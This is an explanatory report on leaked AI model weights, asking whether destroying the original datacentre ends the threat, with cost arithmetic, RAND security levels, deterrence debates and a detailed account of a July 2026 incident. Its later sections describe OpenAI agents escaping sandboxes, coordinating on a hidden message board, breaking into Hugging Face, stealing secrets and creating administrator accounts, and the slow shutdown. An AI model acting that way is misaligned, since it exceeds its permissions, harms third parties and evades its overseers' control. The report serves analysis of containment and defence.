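# Does destroying the original compute end the threat once model weights have leaked?

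## What has leaked when model weights leak, and what does it take to run them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them. The weights are stored as ordinary files, and together with a small amount of code they make up the whole working model. Someone who copies those files from the developer's systems without permission (the security term is exfiltration) has a leaked copy and can run it wherever there is enough hardware.

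This creates a practical problem for governments and AI companies. If a dangerous model has leaked, would it end the threat to shut down or destroy the original compute, meaning the datacentres where the developer trained, stored or ran the model? Or should they focus on finding the copies and denying hardware to whoever holds them? States made similar choices when they killed the leaders of armed groups and when police seized the central servers of criminal networks. How well those cases apply to leaked weights depends on what has leaked and how hard it is to run.

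### Why a copy works as well as the original

The weights start as random numbers. The developer's software feeds in text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word (a token), measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years. A GPU is the type of chip that does most of this work. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

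Inference is the use of a trained model. The software turns a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout. The output depends on the prompt, the weights, the code and some random draws. A correct copy of the weights is identical to the original, so inference doesn't require the data center where the model was trained.

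According to RAND, a thief with the weights would still need only hardware for inference and the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and noted that an engineer could also memorize it and take it out of the building that way.

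A leaked copy of the weights lacks the developer's filters, which are separate software. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights and differ in how much their filters block. A leaked copy also lacks the training data and the research know-how for building a successor, although in a later study, RAND judged such know-how harder to protect than weights because so many people and systems hold parts of it. A stolen model's capabilities stay fixed unless the holder can train it further.

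### Access, imitation and theft

News reports use "leak" for several different events, and they differ a great deal in what is left once the developer pulls the plug.

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security holes. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group could send prompts to Mythos but did not obtain its weights. Anthropic later described what looks like the same incident in a safety report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters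 off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the password that a program uses to reach a hosted model. The access lasted several weeks, including about two weeks in which Mythos was exposed with its blocking filters for biology switched off. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of receiving a tip. Shutting off access works against this kind of leak because the intruders can no longer use the model, though they keep any answers they saved.

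Distillation is harder to undo. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one, so that it picks up some of the same abilities. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said in their advisory that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. These are accusations by a rival government, but distillation itself is a standard technique.

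The imitator has a different set of weights, which it trained and paid for. If the American developer's servers shut down, the imitator would get no new answers to learn from, but its model would keep working at whatever level it had reached. Only theft of the weights puts a working copy of the original model on someone else's machines. RAND counted one case by early 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

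### How big the file is and what it runs on

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so a round trillion weights will do as an example. Engineers commonly store each weight in 8 bits:

10¹² weights × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 1 terabyte

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The second line assumes a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which a good office or home fibre line provides. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive. Both results scale with model size, so a model five times larger takes 11 hours to transfer.

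RAND saw some hope for defenders in these numbers, since a terabyte leaving a building is easier to notice than a password. One protection it listed is hardware that limits how fast data can leave. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing a terabyte would take about three months. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this idea. Some considered it incredibly useful, while others said it would fail and badly hurt legitimate use.

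To run at a reasonable speed, the weights have to fit into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplication. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes and rented from about $3.50 an hour in June 2026 (GPUPriceBook, *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour*, 2026). Prices have been rising. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200, at $5.45 in November, up from $2.12 two years earlier. The older A100, with 80 gigabytes, rented for as little as $0.74 in June (GPUPriceBook, 2026). Someone short of hardware can also round every weight to 4 bits, which halves the file size and usually lowers quality a little.

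| Fewest chips that hold a trillion weights | 8 bits per weight (1,000 GB) | 4 bits per weight (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 192 GB each | 6 chips | 3 chips |
| Rent per hour at $5.45 | about $33 | about $16 |
| A100, 80 GB each | 13 chips | 7 chips |
| Rent per hour at $0.74 | about $10 | about $5 |

These are minimums. A real system needs spare memory, and B200s usually come eight to a server. One such server has 1,536 gigabytes and costs about $44 an hour at the November median, or about $380,000 for a year of continuous use. Using A100s is cheaper but slower, and at 8 bits it requires linking two machines.

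One server can run many instances of a model because all the conversations on it share one set of weights, and each needs only its own working memory for the text so far. If that took 5 gigabytes per conversation (an assumption; it varies widely with the model and the length of the text), the 536 gigabytes left over on the B200 server would hold about a hundred at once. A single server is easy to get and easy to hide. Running a hundred thousand instances at once would take about a thousand servers, with 8,000 chips, and cost about $380 million a year, nearly five times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Even a holder with that much money may not be able to get the chips. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that helps AI laboratories find chips, compared renting a cluster in 2026 to "trying to buy drugs". An operation of that size would also need a datacentre,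 which is harder to hide because it has suppliers and a power bill.

### Who might hold a copy

A state faces the fewest constraints of any holder. It may own datacentres, it can keep the theft secret for years, and it has engineers who can study the weights or train them further, for instance to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. A state might also use the weights to break encryption. In the first days of December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects banking and government traffic, and said adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. A state with a copy of the model that made those discoveries might be able to repeat them.

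Criminal groups already use hosted models, but the developer can close their accounts. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) described attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and said the company had disrupted the activity in every case. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the report shows AI removing the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. A gang with its own copy of the model would keep that benefit without an account that the developer could close. The cost of running it is no great obstacle. The SamSam ransomware operation, which RAND mentions, had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018, enough to rent the eight-chip server for about 15 years.

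If the weights reach the public, for example over a file-sharing network, anyone who can afford to rent a server by the hour can run the model. Most of these people would be harmless. But RAND held that securing particular copies no longer has any value once a model is publicly available, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) raised the same worry about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose.

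The last possible holder is the model itself, acting through agents, which are instances that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. This possibility is less speculative than it was. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI models got out of an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Setting up a lasting copy would still take more than breaking into a company. Of all the holders, agents depend most on other people's computers, because they own no hardware. They would have to rent it with money they had earned or stolen, or take over machines that belong to someone else, and keep doing so for as long as the copy was to run.

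### How well the laboratories guard the weights

Which of these holders is likely depends on who can get the weights out. When RAND took up that question in 2024, few people outside the companies had a way to discuss it. Its researchers interviewed some thirty experts from government, the security industry and the AI laboratories, and listed 38 methods of attack. The list runs from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-ins and military takeover, and RAND found real-world examples for the vast majority. It then defined five security levels by the attacker that each would probably stop:

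- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND said that SL5 was not possible at the time. It would require developing equipment that did not yet exist and keeping weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving customers. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The report also noted that strong security around one copy of the weights is worth little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Developers keep weights in several settings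 (training, research, internal use, the public service, sometimes a customer's own machines), so "the original" may already be in several places before anyone steals it.

Two and a half years later, the leading laboratories are roughly in the middle of the scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That complaint about method is fair, but it matters less because Anthropic itself had written in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. In the undated talk *Security*,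 Lisa Thiergart guessed that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. In September, three researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, 2026, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*).

The main obstacles to better protection are its cost and the delay it causes. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the *Financial Times* that the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten their supply chains and let fewer employees near sensitive information. Mehta (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anthropic accepted some delay at the end of November, when it postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to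 work on safety and security (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls for future AI facilities, aims to protect against top state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Until something like it is in place, capable states are the outsiders most able to steal a frontier model's weights, and they are also the holders most likely to have their own datacentres to run them in.

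## What would the loss of the original datacentre stop, and what would it leave running?

A developer that discovers a theft can unplug the original datacentre's network, cut its power or wipe its disks. A government could also bomb the building. Any of these would stop the work inside, but none would affect a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. A shutdown therefore removes only the part of the threat that still relies on the datacentre at that point.

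### What stops

Shutting down every server that offers the model ends hosted access for customers and for intruders with a stolen key. But a developer rarely needs to do this to stop intruders, because it can cut off only them, as Anthropic did with the contractors who had gained access to Mythos.

Cutting the connection would also interrupt a theft in progress. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a gigabit line, so if the developer reacts after one hour, the thief has 45% of the weights. A model with half its layers missing produces nonsense, because every prompt has to pass through all the layers in turn. A thief who lacked only the last few layers might be able to train replacements, but one with less than half the file would have to redo much of the original training. If the datacentre's hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabit per second,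 the thief would get only 450 megabytes in that hour, less than 0.05% of the file. Stopping a theft partway through is the only case in which disconnecting or destroying the datacentre can prevent a leak altogether, and unplugging a cable would work as well as a missile strike and take less time.

Agents whose model runs in the datacentre stop too. An agent consists of a program that keeps track of the task and a model that the program calls at each step. Even if the program is on a laptop in another country, the agent halts at its next step once the datacentre is gone. Any accounts it has opened, passwords it has collected or ordinary malware it has left on other people's machines remain, and the malware doesn't need a language model to keep working. An agent that has already copied the weights to a rented server and started them there can also keep running without the datacentre.

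The developer's heaviest loss would be the ability to continue training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months, and few sites can do it. The software saves the weights at intervals, so a developer with a recent save elsewhere would lose only the work done since then and the time needed to find another cluster, which could be long with chips as scarce as they were in 2026. The loss would delay the successor model but would not affect the thief's copy.

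Destroying the datacentre also wouldn't deprive a leaked copy of updates. Developers revise their models to correct mistakes, add recent knowledge and block tricks that get around refusals. A leaked copy stops receiving these revisions when it is stolen. A thief who still had access to the developer's systems could steal the next version, but the developer can prevent that by cutting off the access.

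### What keeps running

Leaked copies would keep running after the original datacentre was lost, and so would the developer's own copies in other places, of which there are usually many. Anything people have made from the model's output, such as saved answers and imitations trained by distillation, would also remain.

Large developers concentrate training because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but they spread inference out to be near customers, use chips wherever they can get them and survive local failures. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Every server, or group of linked servers, that answers prompts independently needs a full set of the weights in its memory. In the earlier example, a hundred thousand simultaneous conversations took about a thousand servers, so about a thousand legitimate copies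 would exist before anyone stole one, as well as backups on disks.

A developer that wants to withdraw its model can tell its partners to delete it and can check that they have, but a foreign attacker would have to find and hit every site that holds a copy. If the attacker missed one disk in storage, the developer could restart the model from that copy.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's datacentres

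Cloud companies expect to lose a building occasionally. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its network into regions and each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more datacentres with separate power. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back one another up against a local failure such as a fire or a power cut, while customers are responsible for their own backups further away.

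In March 2026 Iran attacked AWS facilities with drones. AWS said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

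At first the backup system worked. On March 1 AWS described an "isolated power issue" in one UAE zone and said that most of its services had shifted away from the zone and were recovering (update copied by IsDown, 2026). Then a second of the three UAE zones failed. Standard recovery plans assume that most of a region survives, so they failed when two zones were lost at once, according to TeleGeography. AWS was slow to see how bad the damage was. On March 2 it expected that restoring power and connections in the Bahrain zone would take at least a day (Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026), but within hours it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

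Companies that build on AWS advised their users to move elsewhere. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) recommended restoring from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. A month after the strikes, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) urged customers to move immediately instead of waiting for repairs.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in the UAE zone that lost power first, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what the services are designed to withstand. AWS said that most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying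 data that they could still reach.

Model weights would survive such an attack better than most of the data those customers had stored. A bank's records change every second, so even a good backup lacks the last few hours of changes. Weights don't change while a model is in use, so a month-old backup is as good as the original unless the developer has trained a new version since.

Computing power is much harder to replace than data. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, as saying that inference capacity is already scarce. A developer that lost a large site would have to fit its customers onto its remaining sites, and some customers would probably lose service. The loss would not affect a thief running a leaked copy on a single rented server elsewhere.

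### Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's AI project

Some strategists want states to threaten attacks on datacentres as a matter of policy. One such proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, before it succeeded. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate.

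The argument for deterrence starts from the claim that sole control of superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully. According to the argument, rivals could sabotage the project because frontier AI needs enormous datacentres that are hard to hide or defend, and a state that expected sabotage would hold back or negotiate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of datacentres or chip supply chains. The clearest case for acting in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without human help. The paper cites projections that this process would need months to years to produce superintelligence,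 which would leave rivals time to disrupt it.

Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves gradually, so unlike a missile launch, it gives a rival no obvious moment to strike. A strike might also fail, because the developer could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or go underground. And China would have to consider how America might retaliate, since the US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

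The Gulf strikes are some evidence on both sides of this. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regard missile attacks on datacentres as unacceptable. Iran has since carried out something close to one, though during a war, and its Revolutionary Guard cited Amazon's support for the US military as the reason. AWS was still replacing equipment six months later, so rebuilding is possible but slow. But Iran hit three sites, and the leading AI developers have many more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme at all.

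Another objection is that states can't see all of their rivals' progress in AI. Spies can count chips and datacentres, but satellite photographs don't show better algorithms. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less hardware than its US competitors. The essay also imagines the opposite mistake, in which America attacks after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questioned whether the threat of attack gives a state any reason to stop. They argued that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because a state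 determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers an approach built on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what a leak does to the case for a strike. The paper models a race to build human-level AI and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, for which it calculates how much a victory must be worth before a first strike beats waiting:

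V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker takes either way. If I = 1 and D = 100, victory has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of working, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. The paper uses the formula to explain why nuclear deterrence can hold, and argues that deterrence fails in an AI race because the loser would have no way to hit back.

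The formula also applies to leaks, which the paper didn't cover, if π becomes the probability that destroying the original compute removes the capability. While the model exists only in places the attacker knows, π might be high enough to tempt someone to strike. Once an unknown party has a copy, π is close to zero, and hardly any benefit could justify the strike.

MAIM is meant to stop a model from being built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a regime that keeps capabilities low and prevents dangerous systems "from coming into existence or being used". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses an earlier call to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", which likewise assumed that a successful attack would forestall the development of AI smarter than humans. Recovering a leaked copy of a finished model is a different task, and knowing a datacentre's location helps little with it.

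Theft can even serve the purposes of MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney think that stealing models could keep China competitive, in which case America would not pull far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A defender of the proposal, commenting under their essay, called theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between states. So if a copy leaks to another great power, under this theory that power has less reason to bomb the original. *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with criminals and terrorists separately, under nonproliferation, by securing chips and weights in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the United States commit itself to sanctions and other penalties for states that steal weights, which might discourage a theft but wouldn't undo one.

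### How a leaked model ages

Without updates, a leaked copy becomes outdated. Its weights contain no information about anything that happened after its training data ends, including which software holes people have since found and fixed. Meanwhile, other developers release better models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief takes the world's best model on the day it is released, that the model scores 174, and that the best score rises by 14 points a year. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed ones. The table is based on an assumed lag of six months, or 7 points.

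| | Best model | Best open-weight model | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the theft | 174 | 167 | 174 |
| Six months later | 181 | 174 | 174 |
| A year later | 188 | 181 | 174 |

After a year the copy is 14 points behind. On these assumptions, the copy is better than the open models for only about six months, after which anyone can download an equally good model for free. If the open models lagged by less, that period would be shorter.

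How much it helps that a leaked copy falls behind newer models depends on what the holder wants to do with it. In hacking, defenders with a newer model can find the holes that the old one would exploit, so a holder who waits will find fewer of them open, at least among organisations that install their patches. Making a biological weapon depends much less on what defenders do, so if a model can give useful help with that in 2026, it can give the same help in 2036. The arrival of equally good free models doesn't make such a copy any safer, and it gives more people access to the same help.

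The holder can also slow the ageing by fine-tuning the copy, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. The usual method of adjusting every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software keeps track of each weight's error and recent changes. A trillion weights therefore take 16 terabytes, which requires 84 of Nvidia's B200 chips, while six can hold the model for inference. A popular shortcut called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-ons. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the add-on might be two strips of 10,000 by 16. Together they contain 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the hundred million in the block. A criminal group could afford to train such add-ons.

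Fine-tuning can remove refusals, teach the model about a particular company's software or make it better at one kind of attack. It is much less likely to improve the model as broadly as a new training run would. The holder may not need to train the copy on recent facts, because a model with a search tool can look them up. The holder could also train the copy on answers from newer models, as the US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing. A year-old copy may therefore be further behind newer models on a broad index than at the one task its holder cares about.

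Destroying the leading developer's compute could help the holder, because the copy becomes obsolete only if someone keeps building better models. Suppose the destruction cut the yearly rise from 14 points to 9. The copy would then take about 19 months to fall as far behind as it otherwise would in 12. The actual slowdown might be smaller if the developer had close rivals, since they would presumably carry on. But a sabotage campaign that froze AI development everywhere, as MAIM might if it worked very well, would keep a leaked frontier model at the frontier for as long as the freeze lasted.

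### What the defender loses

Destroying the original compute in a hurry may also destroy evidence of the theft. Logs, the datacentre's automatic records, can show which account read the weight files and when, how much data left and where it went. Without them, the developer may never learn whether the thief got the whole file, and so whether there is a leaked copy to look for. Backups protect logs less well than weights because logs grow by the minute, so a backup always lacks the latest entries, which may cover the hours of the theft. If the only logs are in the building, they could be lost, like the data that AWS's customers kept in a single zone.

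The developer also needs a reference copy of the weights. Investigators can use model fingerprints to compare a suspicious model with this copy and see whether one derives from the other. Security staff can run the copy to learn what the thief can now do, what the model's attacks look like and which prompts make it fail. One copy on a machine with no outside connection is enough, so the developer can switch off everything else, as long as it guards that copy at least as well as it guarded the ones it deletes.

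Losing the original datacentre could also stop the defensive work the model was doing. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies to find security holes. If someone stole it and a government then destroyed every server Anthropic could run it on, those companies would lose the tool while the thief kept it. The companies could switch to another developer's model if there was one as good and enough hardware left to run it. Two other RAND proposals, one of them Mazarr's, put resilience ahead of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Such defences could help against a leaked copy even if nobody found out who had it, but many would need datacentres to run in.

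## What did the 2026 OpenAI incident show about shutting a model down?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's response is an unusually well-documented attempt to shut down a model that was doing things its developer had tried to prevent. OpenAI controlled the systems the model ran on and could switch off any of them, but 24 days passed between July 5, when it first took a server away from the agents, and July 29, when it stopped the last known version of the model.

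The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security holes. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each agent had a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes could all reach a shared server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on that server in May, starting with a request for a missing file.

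### Taking away the message board

OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. In late May a team there noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders to an alarm found agents using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders investigated the next day, found that someone had gained administrator access, and took the server offline. They preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on July 6. The rebuild also cleared the message board, a side effect according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet again and started a new board on the rebuilt server.

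Two outside groups, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and Redwood Research (an AI safety group), later studied the new board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board by July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

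Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, before OpenAI knew they were its own. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attackers had reached any OpenAI data.

Botnets have also come back after police took their servers, but these agents came back more easily because OpenAI launched new ones. The old agents had not survived the first shutdown. After the rebuild, OpenAI started new runs with the same research model and the same test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. So the new agents had the same reason to look for help as the old ones.

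The habit may also have persisted in the model's weights. OpenAI says it trained the model during the weeks the first board was up, and that the training sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to collaborate. Wiping the server deleted the old messages but did not change the weights.

The events of July 5 are weak evidence about deliberate takedowns because OpenAI wasn't attempting one. The leaders who handled the crash were repairing a server and closing a security hole, and they didn't know how much the agents were communicating. If they had understood the board, they might have kept the tests switched off, which would have left no agents to build another one.

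Some agents on the second board acted as coordinators. One handed out close to 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Early on July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not discover why. By that morning, the runs of all the central coordinators they had identified were over, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. It's hard to attribute this drop to the loss of the coordinators, because so many ordinary agents stopped too and the attack had found little that helped with the test. Some of the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face source code early on July 13.

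### Stopping the model

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected to the package server. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. In the last agent action in OpenAI's timeline, at 17:34, agents solved a test task in the intended way.

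Extending the shutdown from the test runs to every version of the model took another ten days. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

| Date | What OpenAI shut off | What it still had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| July 19–20 | ExploitGym runs, 311 repositories (storage areas) that agents used for messages, and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Other work using the same family of models |
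| July 23 | All the work it knew of that used the family | One little-used checkpoint |
| July 25 | All training and inference for the main model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| July 29 | That checkpoint | Nothing that it has reported |

OpenAI doesn't explain why it had more to stop on July 25 if its staff had reported everything shut down on July 23. Whatever the reason, the company failed to notice a running version of its own model for at least six days, even though it had its own records to search. Someone looking for a leaked copy on a stranger's server would not have those records.

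Stopping the runs worked where removing the board had failed because the agents needed the board only to cooperate, but needed the model for every step. The model ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled. The agents also had footholds elsewhere. They relayed traffic through a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in someone's account on another service. For a time they also had a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. As far as anyone has reported, none of these footholds contained a model. After the model stops, a script like that can keep checking for commands, but it will receive no new ones.

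Anything the agents left behind could still help another model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on July 19 in which a different OpenAI model found key material from earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential for itself. If OpenAI had stopped only the first model, the second could still have got in. Responders therefore had to stop the agents and also rebuild the affected cluster and its storage.

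OpenAI kept the research model's weights. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys that unlock them. This preserved a reference copy but hindered the outside investigation, because the METR and Redwood researchers could not query the main model they were studying.

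OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Its new monitors read the models' written reasoning and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that went to plan, the process would take about an hour, compared with five and a half hours in July. OpenAI says the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also plans shutdowns that need no human decision.

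The shutdown was disruptive even for a company that could carry it out by itself. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the delays partly to the incident and partly to early signs that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

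### Did any weights leave?

Stopping the model at OpenAI was enough only if no copy was running anywhere else. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the models had apparently spent days on the open internet before anyone intervened. This doesn't necessarily mean the weights had leaked, since a model can stay on the developer's servers while its agents send requests elsewhere. But some AI safety commentators asked how anyone outside OpenAI could be sure the weights had stayed there. They wanted the company to show that no copy was running on someone else's computer, and wanted developers to do the same after every such escape.

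The best reason to think that no weights leaked is that developers usually keep the parts of an agent on separate machines. One server holds the weights and runs the model, another runs the program that tracks the task, and a third hosts the sandbox where the agent's code runs. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and took over supporting systems. To copy the weights, they would also have had to get into the servers that ran the model or the storage where OpenAI kept its checkpoints. A developer has strong commercial reasons to guard those systems more closely, since a competitor could profit from a stolen model, and a break-in there would probably set off more alarms.

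The size of the file is some help to this argument, though less than one might expect. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives in its account of what the agents moved was 731 megabytes. A model of one terabyte, the size used in the earlier examples, would be almost 1,400 times larger. But the agents had internet access, at least on and off, for nearly 12 days:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1.01 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8 million bits per second

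A home connection can send data that fast. If OpenAI's hardware had limited outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, only about 13% of the file could have left in that time. Such a limit on the servers that hold the weights would be strong evidence that the whole file didn't leave, if OpenAI showed that the limit was in place and that the agents couldn't change it.

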